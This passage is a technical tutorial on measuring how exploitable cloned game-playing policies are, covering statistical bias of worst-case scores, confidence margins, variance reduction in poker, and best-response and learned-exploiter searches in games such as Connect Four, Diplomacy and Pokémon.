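The general result is usually stated for maximums. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (van Hasselt, 2013) proves that the highest of several unbiased averages overestimates the highest true mean unless a truly best option is certain to have the highest average. Multiplying every score by −1 gives the corresponding result for minimums. The paper also cites an experiment in which researchers tried various classifier settings on an artificial problem. The lowest error rate they measured was 41.7%, although the actual rate was 50%.

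A limit on the bias comes from Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*. If M averages have independent errors and their variances add up to V, the bias can't exceed

√( (M − 1) / (2M) ) × √V

For eight opponents this is 0.042 at 2,000 games each and 0.084 at 500, whatever the true scores and draw rates.

The bias shrinks quickly when one opponent is clearly the hardest. With two equally hard opponents and 2,000 games against each, the bias is −0.013, but it shrinks to about −0.003 if one of them is harder by 0.03. A policy that does equally well against all eight opponents therefore looks about 0.03 worse than it is, while a policy that does much worse against one opponent gets a score close to its true worst.

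Even a perfect policy can appear exploitable. In rock-paper-scissors, the equal mixture has an expected score of 0 against every opponent. If it plays 2,000 rounds each against constant rock, constant paper and constant scissors, the lowest of its three average scores is about −0.015 in expectation. A tester who treated 0.015 as a lower bound on exploitability would wrongly conclude that the equilibrium policy can be beaten.

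In poker, the tester can reduce the bias by dealing the same shuffled decks against every opponent. The luck of the cards then moves all the averages in the same direction and has less influence on which one is lowest. Viakhirev and colleagues measured a similar effect when choosing the best of eight configurations of a language model. The winner's accuracy was overstated by 3.1 percentage points when all eight answered the same 64 exam questions, and by 18.9 points when each answered its own eight questions. Much of this difference arises because sharing gave each configuration eight times as many questions. Sharing decks doesn't give the tester more hands per opponent, so the improvement in poker is probably smaller.

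No formula removes the bias in every case. Van Hasselt cites proofs of this for normal and several other distributions. For games that end in a win or a loss, the expected value of any estimate from a fixed number of games is a polynomial in the win probabilities. The true minimum has a corner where one opponent replaces another as the worst, so no polynomial can match it everywhere.

### A margin that covers every opponent

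Since any of the eight averages could be the unlucky one, the ordinary 95% margin is too narrow for the lowest. Hoeffding's inequality gives a wider margin that allows for this. For results between −1 and +1, it bounds the probability that an average misses the true score by t or more:

P( |average − true score| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp(−nt²/2)

With k opponents, the probability that at least one average misses by that much is at most k times as large. Setting this total to 5% and solving for t gives

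t = √( 2 ln(2k/0.05) / n )

For eight opponents, t is 0.076 with 2,000 games against each and 0.152 with 500. If every average is within t of its true score, the lowest average is within t of the true worst score, because no average can be more than t below the true worst score and the average against the truly worst opponent is at most t above it.

A reported worst score of −0.40 at 2,000 games therefore means, with at least 95% confidence, that the true worst score lies between −0.476 and −0.324. In a symmetric game, the policy's exploitability is then at least 0.324. Adding opponents widens the margin slowly because the number of opponents, k, appears inside a logarithm. Going from eight opponents to 80 increases the margin from 0.076 to 0.090.

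Hoeffding's inequality holds for any number of games and any mixture of wins, draws and losses, but it is conservative. A normal approximation with the same correction for eight opponents uses 2.73 standard errors, which gives margins of 0.061 and 0.122. The approximation is accurate enough at these sample sizes unless the policy wins or loses nearly every game.

### Fresh games against the worst opponent

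Playing 2,000 games against each of eight opponents takes 16,000 games, and most of them go to opponents who don't set the minimum. A two-stage test uses the games more efficiently and removes the bias caused by reporting the same lucky or unlucky games that picked the opponent:

1. Play a first batch of, say, 500 games against every opponent, half in each seat.
2. Choose the opponent with the lowest average.
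3. Play a new batch against that opponent alone, with the number of games fixed in advance.
4. Report the average of the new batch, and publish the first-batch averages separately.

With the same total of 16,000 games, this leaves 12,000 for the new batch. The margin for the chosen opponent falls from 0.044 to 0.018.

The new average is unbiased for the chosen opponent, but that opponent may not be the worst one. If it isn't, the clone's true score against it is higher than the true worst score, so the procedure is biased upward. For example, suppose the clone's true scores against two opponents differ by 0.047. After 500 games against each, the tester picks the wrong one about 23% of the time, which makes the average bias +0.011. Reporting the lower of the two first-batch averages would have given a bias of −0.008, which is slightly smaller in size. Van Hasselt shows that this can happen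 more generally, so fresh games don't always reduce the size of the bias. But when the opponents are equally hard, any choice is correct, so fresh games remove the bias.

The two-stage test is especially useful for bounding exploitability. A policy's expected score against any opponent gives a lower bound, even if the policy would score lower against another opponent on the list, so the tester can use the ordinary margin for the new batch without correcting for the number of opponents. If the new average is −0.40 over 12,000 games of a symmetric game, the exploitability is at least about 0.38.

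A tester who can't play more games can split the existing ones in half, choose the opponent on one half and score it on the other. They can then swap the halves and average the two results. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) notes that this average has a lower variance than either result alone. But each choice of opponent uses only half the games, so the tester will pick the wrong one more often.

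### Dropping opponents along the way

The first batch can also be adaptive. Best-arm identification, named after the arms of slot machines, is the statistical problem of finding the best of several options in as few trials as possible. Here each opponent is an arm, and the "best" arm is the opponent against which the policy scores lowest.

One simple method is to check the averages at a few planned points and drop opponents that are clearly not the worst. Suppose the tester plans to look after 500, 2,000 and 8,000 games per opponent. With eight opponents and three looks there are 24 averages that could go wrong, so the Hoeffding margin becomes

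r = √( 2 ln(2 × 24/0.05) / n )

At each look, the tester drops any opponent whose average is more than 2r above the lowest. The cutoffs are 0.33, 0.17 and 0.083. This rule keeps the worst opponent whenever all the averages are within r of their true values, which happens with at least 95% probability.

If a clone scores −0.5 against one opponent, −0.4 against another and 0 against the remaining six, those six will almost certainly drop out after 500 games each. The other two remain after 2,000 games because the 0.1 gap between their scores is below the cutoff, and the one with the −0.4 score will probably drop out after 8,000. The test takes 19,000 games, compared with 64,000 if all eight opponents had played 8,000 each.

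The number of games needed to tell which of two opponents scores higher against the policy grows with the inverse square of the gap between their average scores. Opponents 0.01 apart take about a hundred times as many games as opponents 0.1 apart. But choosing the wrong opponent from the closer pair causes an error of only 0.01, so it makes sense to set a tolerance beforehand and stop once the remaining opponents can't differ by more than that.

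The averages from an adaptive test are biased. An opponent that looks easy because the policy got lucky drops out early, and the policy's average against it stays too high because no further games correct it. Choosing the lowest remaining average biases the reported score downward, and the two errors may not cancel. The tester should therefore play fresh games against the final opponent here too. The result can still be too high if the worst opponent dropped out by mistake. If several opponents remain and the tester reports the lowest of their fresh averages, the score will again be biased slightly downward.

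### Detecting a difference between two policies

Comparing two policies takes more games than measuring one, because both averages contain errors. To detect a true difference of d against a single opponent, with a 5% two-sided test and an 80% chance of success, each policy needs about

n = 2 × variance × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

games. The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% chance, which statisticians call the test's power. For a variance of 1 and a difference of 0.05, this is about 6,300 games per policy. A difference of 0.05 in win-loss score is 2.5 percentage points in win rate when there are no draws.

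With 2,000 games per policy, the chance of detecting that difference is about 35%, and with 500 it is about 12%. The smallest difference detectable with 80% power is about 0.09 with 2,000 games and 0.18 with 500. If half the games are draws, the variance is at most 0.5, which halves the required number of games.

These calculations assume that the opponent is fixed in advance. Two policies may have different worst opponents. Each policy then needs a first batch of games to find its worst opponent and about 6,300 fresh games against that opponent. Finding no significant difference in a smaller test is only weak evidence that two policies are equally exploitable.

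### Chips and the luck of the cards

Margin scores usually need many more games. In *A Tool for the Direct Assessment of Poker Decisions*, Billings and Kan measured the standard deviation of a single hand of two-player limit hold'em. It ranged from 4.7 small bets (a small bet equals the big blind in this game) when a cautious program called PsOpti4 played itself to 6.9 when a player that always calls faced one that always raises. After 2,000 hands, the 95% margin of error is between 0.21 and 0.30 big blinds per hand. According to the paper, a difference of 0.06 is typical of a professional against a mediocre player. Reducing the margin of error to 0.06 would take roughly 24,000 to 50,000 hands.

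A player that always calls and one that always raises break even against each other in the long run. In one match between them, one player won about 0.25 small bets per hand over 10,000 hands, which is more than three standard errors from zero. That result looks so unlikely partly because Billings and Kan picked those hands out of a 100,000-hand match for their dramatic rise. The lowest average in an opponent set is also picked for being extreme, so it looks worse than it should.

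If the standard deviation is 5 big blinds per hand and eight opponents are equally hard, the policy's lowest average after 2,000 hands against each is biased by about −0.16 big blinds per hand. Hoeffding's inequality gives too wide a margin to be useful here because it depends on the largest possible loss. If the rules allow four bets per round, a player can lose 24 big blinds in one hand, and the margin that holds for all eight opponents at once is 24 × 0.076, or about 1.8 big blinds per hand. That is more than twice the 0.75 that a policy loses by always folding. The normal approximation with an estimated standard deviation gives a margin of about 0.31.

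Removing some of the luck reduces the number of games needed to reach a given error. One way to do this is the duplicate format from the previous section, which replays each deal with seats and cards exchanged. The Annual Computer Poker Competition used this format, according to *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (2023). Billings and Kan tested it with 400,000 deals between PsOpti4 and a newer version, PsOpti6. The standard deviation was 4.75 small bets for a single hand and 1.64 for the average of a duplicate pair.

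The paper describes this as an 8.4-fold reduction in variance, but a pair takes two hands to play. Averaging two unrelated hands would halve the variance, giving a standard deviation of 4.75/√2, or 3.36, so the reduction for the same number of hands is about 4.2-fold. The tester has to count each pair as one observation when calculating the standard error.

Duplicate play stops cancelling luck once the two versions of a hand diverge. If one player folds where the other continued, the remaining cards matter in only one of the two hands. The benefit also depends on the game. In tests of no-limit poker programs, *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016) combined duplicate matches with averaging over the cards the opponent might have held. Using both methods shortened the confidence intervals by about 20%, which reduces the number of hands needed for the same precision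 by only about a third.

Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, remove luck within each hand as well. Their method needs a value function, which is a rough estimate of how much a player can expect to win from each situation. Whenever a card is dealt, the method subtracts the estimated value after that card from the average value over all the cards that could have come, and adds the difference to the player's result. A lucky card therefore lowers the adjusted result and an unlucky one raises it. The method makes the same correction for a player's random choice of action if the tester knows the player's probabilities:

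adjusted result = result + sum of (average value before the choice − value after the choice)

For example, against constant scissors, the paper-heavy policy from earlier sections loses a point when it plays paper and draws when it plays scissors, for an expected score of −2/3. If the value function gives −1 for paper and 0 for scissors, the average value before the choice is −2/3. The adjusted result is −1 + (−2/3 + 1) = −2/3 when the policy plays paper and 0 + (−2/3 − 0) = −2/3 when it plays scissors, so one round gives the exact expected score.

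If the value function wrongly gives −1/2 for paper, the average value before the choice is −1/3, and the adjusted results are −5/6 for paper and −1/3 for scissors. Their average, weighted by 2/3 and 1/3, is still −2/3, and they are half as far apart as the raw results. A bad value function can leave a lot of noise, but it can't bias the estimate, because each correction averages zero when the tester uses the right probabilities.

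AIVAT also averages over the private cards that the known player might have held, weighting each possible hand by how likely that player was to hold it and play as it did. The opponent couldn't see those cards, so it would have acted the same way whichever they were. AIVAT is well suited to testing a frozen clone because the tester can read the probability of every action directly from the network.

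In no-limit hold'em with starting stacks of 100 big blinds, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation from about 13 big blinds per hand to 4, so the same precision takes about a tenth as many hands. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports that the method did even better in DeepStack, a stronger poker program.

The savings depend on how well the value function fits the players. Burch and colleagues computed their value function from equilibrium self-play. In Leduc poker, their method removed 99.8% of the standard deviation when both players used the same equilibrium strategy and one player's strategy was known. When the opponent called or raised at random, the reduction was between 48% and 75%, depending on whose strategies the method used. An opponent that exploits a clone may also play very differently from the players used to compute the value function, so the saving in a worst-case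 test may be less than tenfold.

The tester also has to fix the value function before seeing the results. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) trained a value function to minimize the variance on 10,000 hands played by the poker program Pluribus and human professionals, then used it to evaluate the same hands. All 14 players appeared to win more than two big blinds per hand, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. Other value functions made Pluribus appear to win or lose overwhelmingly on the same data. The proof that AIVAT is unbiased doesn't cover a value function chosen using the hands it evaluates.

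### Variation between training runs

Everything so far concerns one frozen clone. Retraining the same network on the same data with different random starting weights produces a different clone with a different true worst score. Playing more games with one clone makes the estimate of its worst score more precise but doesn't show how much the clones differ.

Lei and colleagues repeated each experiment three times. Their plain clone's worst score in Pong was −0.832 ± 0.011, and luck in the games alone would produce a standard error of about 0.012. In Connect Four it was −0.353 ± 0.119, but luck in the games accounts for only about 0.021, so the clones must have differed a good deal. If 0.119 is the standard deviation across runs, a 95% interval for the method's average worst score is about ±0.30, because three runs give a very poor estimate of the spread.

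Let τ be the standard deviation of the true scores across training runs, R the number of runs and n the number of games each clone plays against a given opponent. The variance of the average score over runs is

( τ² + variance of one game / n ) / R

Suppose τ is 0.1 and the variance of one game is 1. Three runs with 2,000 games each give a standard error of 0.059. Playing ten times as many games per run lowers it only to 0.058. Ten runs with 600 games each lower it to 0.034 with the same total of 6,000 games, but they require training seven more clones.

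But averaging over runs doesn't remove the bias of the minimum, because every clone's worst score has it. With 600 games against each of eight equally hard opponents, the bias is about −0.058 no matter how many clones the developer trains. The developer still needs fresh games against each clone's worst opponent.

To estimate the worst score to expect from a single clone, the tester should find each clone's worst score and then average those scores. If the tester first averages the clones' scores against each opponent and then takes the minimum, the result is the worst score of a player that picks one of the clones at random before each game. That score can be higher, as with the coin toss between two clones in an earlier section.

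A developer who trains several clones and reports only the best one introduces a bias in the opposite direction. Viakhirev and colleagues compared 16 copies of a digit classifier that differed only in their random seeds. Their accuracies on the full set of test images differed by up to 2.4 percentage points, but most of the best copy's apparent advantage in smaller tests came from luck. Choosing the best clone is reasonable if the developer plans to use only that one, but its published score should come from games that were not used to choose it.

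### What more games can't show

A clone that wins all 2,000 games against an opponent has an observed variance of zero, so the ordinary formula gives a margin of zero, which is too optimistic. If the true probability of losing is l, the chance of no losses in 2,000 games is (1 − l)²⁰⁰⁰, which falls below 5% when l is above about 0.15%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the clone's long-run loss rate against that opponent is at most about 0.15%, or 3 games in 2,000. For the same confidence about eight opponents at once, with no losses in 2,000 games against each, the limit rises to about 0.25%.

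Neither limit applies to opponents outside the set. A missing opponent might beat the clone in every game without changing the results against the listed opponents. Playing more games only brings the lowest average closer to the true worst score over the set. For the paper-heavy policy against constant rock and constant paper, that score is still +1/3 after two million rounds. Once the margin is smaller than any difference that matters to the tester, it is better to play the next 2,000 games against a new opponent.

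## Searching for an opponent that beats the policy

A tester can search for an opponent that beats a particular policy, instead of relying on a fixed list of opponents built for other purposes. Because the policy is frozen, the search has a fixed target. How thorough the search can be depends mostly on the size of the game. In small games, a computer can find the best response exactly. In larger games, the tester has to settle for an exploiter, which may do much worse against the policy than a best response would.

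### Exact best responses

Suppose the exploiter moves first in a short game. It can play a safe move, which leads to a draw, or a gambit. The policy has two replies to the gambit. One refutes it and wins the game for the policy. The other is a mistake, after which the exploiter can choose between a winning move and a drawing one. The policy, a clone, finds the refutation 30% of the time.

Backward induction starts at the end of the game and works towards the beginning:

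1. After the mistake, the exploiter picks the winning move, so that position is worth +1 to it.
2. At the policy's turn, the exploiter can expect the average over the clone's replies, which is 0.3 × (−1) + 0.7 × (+1) = +0.4.
3. At the start, the gambit is worth +0.4 and the safe move 0, so the best response is the gambit.

The policy therefore scores −0.4 against a best response. With perfect play on both sides, the game is a draw, so the policy's exploitability in this seat is 0.4.

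A program that solves the game itself would reject the gambit, because it assumes that the policy finds the refutation at step 2, which makes the gambit worth −1. The best-response calculation instead uses the policy's actual move probabilities. It takes the largest value wherever the exploiter moves, and the probability-weighted average wherever the policy moves or a chance event occurs.

If the program stores its results, it needs to work out each position only once. That is easy for Tic-Tac-Toe, which has 765 positions. Connect Four has more than 4 × 10¹², and Viano and colleagues judged an exact best response to their clones infeasible to compute. Böck solved the game on an ordinary computer, but a best response to a clone also depends on the clone's probabilities, so computing one could take trillions of neural network runs.

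### Games with hidden cards

Hidden information adds a restriction that is easy to get wrong. Suppose the policy and the exploiter each put one chip in the pot. The policy receives an ace or a queen with equal probability, and the exploiter always holds a king. The policy can check, in which case the higher card wins the pot, or bet one more chip. If it bets, the exploiter can call or fold. The policy always bets with an ace and bets 60% of the time with a queen.

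| Policy's card and action | Probability | Exploiter's result if it folds | Exploiter's result if it calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ace, bet | 0.5 | −1 | −2 |
| Queen, bet | 0.3 | −1 | +2 |
| Queen, check | 0.2 | +1 (no decision) | +1 (no decision) |

When the policy bets, the exploiter can't tell whether the hidden card is an ace or a queen. The two cases form one information set, so the exploiter must choose the same action for both. Folding contributes −0.5 − 0.3 = −0.8 to its average payoff, and calling contributes −1 + 0.6 = −0.4, so it should call. Adding the 0.2 from when the policy checks brings its average payoff to −0.2.

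The policy therefore scores +0.2 chips against a best response. It could have guaranteed 1/3 of a chip by betting with only a third of its queens, so its exploitability is 1/3 − 1/5, or about 0.13 chips.

An incorrectly written program might choose the better action in each row separately, folding against the ace and calling against the queen. The exploiter would then appear to win 0.3 chips per game, which implies an exploitability of about 0.63, nearly five times the true figure. No opponent could win that much without seeing the policy's card, so the result wouldn't be a valid lower bound.

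The correct rule is to choose, for each information set, the action a that maximises

Σ P(h) × u(h, a)

Here h runs over the hidden situations in the set, P(h) is the probability that the deal and the policy's actions lead to h, and u(h, a) is the exploiter's expected payoff after taking action a in h. The program works through later information sets first, since u depends on the choices made there. The exploiter's earlier actions don't affect the comparison, because they are the same for every h in the set.

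For years, two-player limit hold'em was too large for this calculation. In *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (2011), Johanson, Waugh and colleagues made it practical by reorganising the work around the cards and bets that both players can see. Researchers could then measure the exploitability of a program that plays the full game instead of estimating it from matches.

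### Local best response

No-limit hold'em is far larger, because players can choose the size of their bets. Lisý and Bowling proposed local best response, a substitute that takes less computation, in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*. As *OpenHoldem* (2020), a benchmark for poker programs, describes it, the exploiter tracks how likely the policy is to hold each possible set of cards. It then looks one action ahead and assumes that both players will check or call for the rest of the hand.

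For example, suppose the pot holds 10 chips and the exploiter considers betting 5. It calculates that the policy would fold 60% of the time, and that the exploiter would win 20% of showdowns against the hands that call. The bet is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (0.2 × 15 − 0.8 × 5) = 5.6 chips

If the exploiter would win 35% of showdowns against all the hands the policy might hold, checking is worth 3.5 chips, so it bets.

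The assumption that nobody bets again is often wrong, but it only affects which action the exploiter picks. The tester records what the exploiter actually wins against the policy, so the lower bound on exploitability remains valid even if crude planning makes it loose.

Lisý and Bowling found that several leading poker programs lost more to this simple opponent than they would have lost by folding every hand. Those programs approximated an equilibrium rather than imitating players, and they had done well in competitions against other programs.

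Timbers and colleagues object that local best response relies on poker knowledge and is sensitive to choices such as its heuristics. Checking and calling to the end is a natural default in poker, but chess has no obvious equivalent.

### Learned best responses

Reinforcement learning does not require a rule of thumb. A learning program plays against the frozen policy and receives the result as its reward. *OpenHoldem* includes a method of this kind for no-limit poker. After training, the tester plays the trained program against the policy and estimates how much the program wins, using AIVAT to reduce the effect of luck on the estimate.

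Timbers and colleagues combine learning with search. Their method, ISMCTS-BR, adapts Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates moves by simulating many continuations, to the problem of finding a best response in games with hidden information. It works roughly as follows:

1. When it is the exploiter's turn, the program samples the hidden information, giving more weight to possibilities in which the frozen policy would have acted as it did.
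2. It simulates the game from there. On the exploiter's turns it favours moves that have done well or that it has seldom tried, and on the policy's turns it samples from the policy's own probabilities.
3. When a simulation reaches a new position, a neural network estimates the result, and the program updates the averages for the moves that led there.
4. After many simulations, the exploiter makes its move in the real game.
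5. The program trains the network on the finished games and the moves the search preferred, then plays more games with the improved network.

In the card game above, the program would give the policy a queen in 37.5% of the simulations that follow a bet, because the total probability of a bet is 0.8 and queens contribute 0.3 of it. In the gambit example, sampling the clone's replies would show the gambit succeeding 70% of the time, whereas an ordinary chess-style search would reject it.

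Timbers and colleagues tested the method on small games, where they could calculate exploitability exactly, and its estimates approached the true values. They also applied it to larger games, where it learned to exploit agents based on AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that combines search with a network trained by self-play. These results show that a strong policy isn't necessarily hard to exploit, but they don't show how exploitable a clone is, because self-play covers different positions from human games.

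### Why a failed search proves little

An opponent that beats the policy gives a lower bound on the policy's exploitability, no matter how the tester found that opponent. Anyone with both programs can check the result by replaying the match. If the search finds no such opponent, the policy may be robust, or the search may have been too weak.

Exploration is often a problem. Suppose a Connect Four clone loses only to one particular sequence of ten moves. A learner that starts with random moves would play that sequence about once in 7¹⁰, or 280 million, games. If it loses every other game, it can't tell from those losses whether it is getting closer.

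Viano and colleagues built a small version of this problem to compare ways of collecting training data. In their game, each player has two actions, and an opponent can exploit the clone only after a specific sequence of eight actions. Random exploration had great difficulty reaching that point, while exploration that favoured unfamiliar situations succeeded. The paper gives the expected number of random attempts as 2⁷ = 128, which would be right for seven free choices, but eight would need 256. On a 5 by 5 grid, random exploration did slightly better than the other method. A search method that works well in one game may therefore be a poor choice for another.

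Repeating a failed search provides only limited evidence that the policy has no weakness. If each independent training run has a probability p of finding a weakness, five runs all fail with probability (1 − p)⁵, which is below 5% only when p is above about 45%. Five failures are therefore compatible with a method that finds the weakness 40% of the time, and also with a weakness that the method almost never finds.

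When a search fails to find an opponent that beats the clone, the tester can make that result more informative by running the same search on a policy with a known weakness. For example, they could alter a copy of the clone so that it blunders in one rare position. If the search doesn't find an opponent that exploits the blunder, its failure against the original clone means very little. If it does, the tester has some evidence that the search can find flaws about as hard to reach as that one.

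### Exploiting cloned Diplomacy players

In *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020) tested a clone trained on about 116,000 human games of Diplomacy. The game's seven players simultaneously move armies and fleets around a map of Europe, and in the no-press version they can't exchange messages.

The seven players together may have between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴ legal combinations of orders per turn, so no program can try them all. The team used a method called sampled best response. Each turn, the exploiter samples a few guesses at the other six players' orders and a set of candidate orders for itself. It works out the position each combination would produce, estimates that position's value with a neural network, and plays the candidate with the highest average value. Like local best response, it plans only one turn ahead.

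To measure exploitability, the team seats one exploiter against six copies of the clone. If all seven players were copies, each would average 1/7, or 14.3%. The paper's results include several programs that played in this position:

| Single player | Average score against six copies of the clone |
|---|---|
| The clone itself | 14.1% |
| Sampled best response built only from human data | 15.8% |
| Program trained further by reinforcement learning | 25.9% |
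| Sampled best response built from another such program | 32.2% |

The exploiter in the second row used the clone to predict the other players' orders and to suggest its own. It evaluated positions with a network trained on the results of human games. Although it targeted the clone, it scored only 1.5 percentage points above an equal share. The player in the last row scored much higher, even though it wrongly assumed in its planning that its opponents would play as it did.

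Without that last player, a tester might have concluded that the clone was hard to exploit. Anthony and colleagues explain that the value estimates learned from human games are wrong for games between clones. The clone may not usually win from a position where a person usually would. For their strongest exploiter of the clone, they therefore took the value network and some of the candidate orders from a reinforcement learning program.

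The human-data exploiter was also a poor player overall. When the team reversed the seating, a single ordinary clone scored 28.1% against six copies of the exploiter. An exploiter only has to beat its target, so testers shouldn't judge it by its general strength.

The team also tested the clone and the reinforcement learning programs against more uniform exploiters, which all used the same value network, from a separate training run, and took candidate orders from the clone. In this test, two of the three reinforcement learning methods produced programs that were less exploitable than the clone. The comparison was no longer clear when the team used the strongest exploiter it had found for each program. The team suspects that it lacked a good enough value network for games involving the clone, which may have weakened its search for exploiters of the clone.

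A low score in the uniform test doesn't prove that a policy plays well. As the paper points out, a group of players could follow a fixed script and unite against anyone who departs from it. The exploiter would do badly even though each member was a weak player. This can't happen in a two-player game, where the exploiter faces only one opponent.

The team also tested each network at several temperatures. To apply a temperature t, the program raises each action's probability to the power 1/t and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature below 1 makes the most probable action even more likely. All the networks were least exploitable at t = 0.5. The team suggests that lower temperatures make play too predictable, while higher ones allow too many bad moves.

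The effect depends on the game and the policy. At t = 0.5, the paper-heavy rock-paper-scissors policy would play paper 80% of the time instead of two thirds, which raises its exploitability from 0.67 to 0.8. A tester should therefore attack the policy at the temperature at which people will use it.

Some weaknesses can be found without a search. One version of the clone failed to win a few of its games against random players. The team found that in those games the clone had ordered all its units to stay put for many turns in a row. The recordings include people who abandoned their games, and the clone had apparently learned to copy them.

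### Training exploiters for Pokémon

*VGC-Bench* trains exploiters for the official tournament format of Pokémon, where each side has two Pokémon in play at once. The researchers trained a clone on human games from a collection of more than 700,000 battle logs, then trained copies of it further with reinforcement learning. They did this separately with 1, 4, 16 and 64 teams of Pokémon, and chose the highest-ranked policy from each group for the exploitability test. All four policies were clones with further training, so the test did not include the clone on its own.

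The researchers trained two kinds of exploiter against each policy, one starting from random weights and the other from the clone. They repeated the test with policies from five training runs, and nearly all the exploiters eventually won about 100% of their games. The one notable exception was the policy trained on a single team, which held out better against exploiters that started from random weights. Exploiters that started from the clone still beat it almost every time.

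If the researchers had used only random starts, they would have overestimated how robust that policy was. An earlier version of *VGC-Bench* explains that a random player seldom beats a strong policy, so it gets little reward to learn from. The exploiters in that version started from the clone and reached a win rate of about 100% against all four policies after three million training steps. The paper advises running several trials whenever an exploiter falls short of 100%.

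Every exploiter trained with the same team, even when the policy under test had learned to use 64 teams. A 100% win rate with that team doesn't show how often an exploiter could win if the policy used one of the others.

Human testers did much worse than the trained exploiters. The researchers asked three people to each play five consecutive games against the single-team policy and look for weaknesses. The policy won all five games against an intermediate player, two of five against an advanced player, and at least one against an expert who had competed in several world championships. The researchers call these tests anecdotal and report that strong players could adapt and beat the policy after enough games. A policy that does well against a few people in short matches may still lose nearly every game to an opponent trained for millions of steps.

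The plain clone was so weak that a search was hardly necessary. In the earlier version's single-team tournament, it won only 4 of 100 games against a policy that started as a copy of the clone and then trained against its own past versions. Pokémon battles in this test had no draws, so the clone's win-loss score was −0.92.

The same tournament shows why a tester should try the available opponents before training new ones. A scripted player won all 100 of its games against one reinforcement learning policy, A, even though A beat another policy, B, 62 to 38, and B beat the scripted player 60 to 40. Running a few existing programs takes much less computation than three million training steps, and here it found an opponent that a trained exploiter could hardly have outperformed.

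### A solver-guided opponent in Connect Four

Viano and colleagues tested clones in Connect Four, where the first player can always win with perfect play. Their clones moved first and learned from games played by a perfect solver. The team compared plain cloning with the interactive method described earlier, in which the solver supplies moves for unfamiliar positions.

A perfect opponent wouldn't be the hardest test. When it is losing, the solver plays the moves that delay defeat longest. The clone has seen those moves in training and may have memorised the replies. The team therefore built an opponent that behaves differently depending on the solver's verdict:

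1. While the solver judges the position lost for the opponent, it picks at random among inferior moves, avoiding any that would let the clone win on the next turn.
2. Once the clone makes a mistake that gives the opponent a winning position, it plays perfectly for the rest of the game.

The random moves take the clone away from the games it learned from, and the perfect play punishes its mistakes. (The paper doesn't explain what the opponent does when a mistake leads to a drawn position.)

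For comparison, the team added five noisy versions of the solver. Each chooses a move with probability proportional to exp(score/T), where the score is the solver's rating of the move and T runs from 1 to 5. A higher T makes the choice more random. The entropy column shows this randomness, which would be about 1.95 for an even choice among the board's seven columns.

| Opponent | Entropy | Plain clone's win rate | Interactive method's win rate |
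|---|---|---|---|
| Solver-guided exploiter | not reported | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Noisy solver, T = 1 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| Noisy solver, T = 2 | 1.25 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Noisy solver, T = 3 | 1.45 | 0.21 | 0.81 |
| Noisy solver, T = 4 | 1.59 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| Noisy solver, T = 5 | 1.69 | 0.54 | 0.97 |

The figures are averages over three training runs. The plain clone won only 54% of its games even against the noisiest solver. The interactive method did much better against all six opponents, but still won only 21% of its games against the exploiter.

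The exploiter adds little to the test of the plain clone, which already had a win rate of zero against the noisy solver with T = 1. It matters more for the interactive method, whose lowest win rate against the noisy solvers was 32%.

These are win rates, so they don't separate draws from losses. A policy that wins a fraction w of its games has a win-loss score s between 2w − 1, if it loses the rest, and w, if it draws them. The plain clone's win rate of 0.00 therefore corresponds to a score between −1 and 0, and the interactive method's 0.21 to a score between −0.58 and +0.21.

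A win rate still limits exploitability in this seat. The game value is +1 and s can't exceed w, so

exploitability ≥ 1 − s ≥ 1 − w

This gives lower bounds of 1 for the plain clone and 0.79 for the interactive method, out of a maximum of 2. If there were no draws, the bounds would rise to 2 and 1.58. We can't tell which bounds to use without the number of draws, which is unpublished.

The true exploitability of the interactive method may be higher than either bound. The exploiter chooses its unusual moves at random and doesn't remember which ones worked. If a policy always plays its most probable move, an opponent who has beaten it once can repeat the same moves and win every game. A single loss would then show that its exploitability is 2, even if the policy won 21% of its games against the exploiter. If the policy samples its moves, the repeated line works only when the policy makes the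 same choices again, so the opponent would have to learn which lines work most often.

Testers could build a similar opponent for chess with a strong engine in place of the solver. The exploiter would play unusual moves that the engine rates as only slightly inferior, then switch to the engine's top choices once the clone makes a serious mistake. The moves should be only slightly inferior because a chess game starts roughly level, and a worse move could lose a position the exploiter might have won. The engine's evaluations could also be wrong, but the game results would still give a valid lower bound on the clone's exploitability.

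### How to report a search

Readers can't interpret an exploiter's score without knowing how much effort went into finding a weakness. The tester should report how many games or steps the exploiter trained for, how much it searched before each move, and how it was initialized. A graph of its score against the amount of training is even more useful because it shows whether the score was still rising when training stopped. If it was, more training would probably find a larger weakness.

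The lower bound on exploitability can depend heavily on the exploiter's budget. Anthony and colleagues ran an exploiter against one of their reinforcement learning networks and varied the number of guesses the exploiter sampled about the other players' orders. The bound was 0.160 with one guess per turn, 0.251 with two and 0.341 with four, and nothing suggests that it would have stopped rising at four. (These seem to be the exploiter's scores above an equal share of 1/7, since a few of the other figures are negative.)

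The tester should also describe the exploiter's access to the policy. An exploiter trained by ordinary reinforcement learning only needs to play games against the policy, as a customer or a rival could. ISMCTS-BR and local best response also need the policy's probabilities in situations that the tester chooses. The Connect Four exploiter needs a solver but no information about the clone except its moves. All these methods can give valid lower bounds, but a weakness that takes full access to find may be less of a practical threat if the owner keeps the policy private. Once someone has found the weakness, though, others may be able to use it without that access.

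The tester should also report failed attempts. If one training run out of ten produced a successful exploiter, the lower bound is as valid as if all ten had, but the weakness was probably harder to find. The tester should choose the best run first and then measure its win rate in new games. *VGC-Bench* instead defines exploitability by the highest win rate an exploiter reaches during training. Luck inflates this figure, just as it lowers the lowest average in an opponent set, but the effect on the paper's results is small because most of them are close to 100%.

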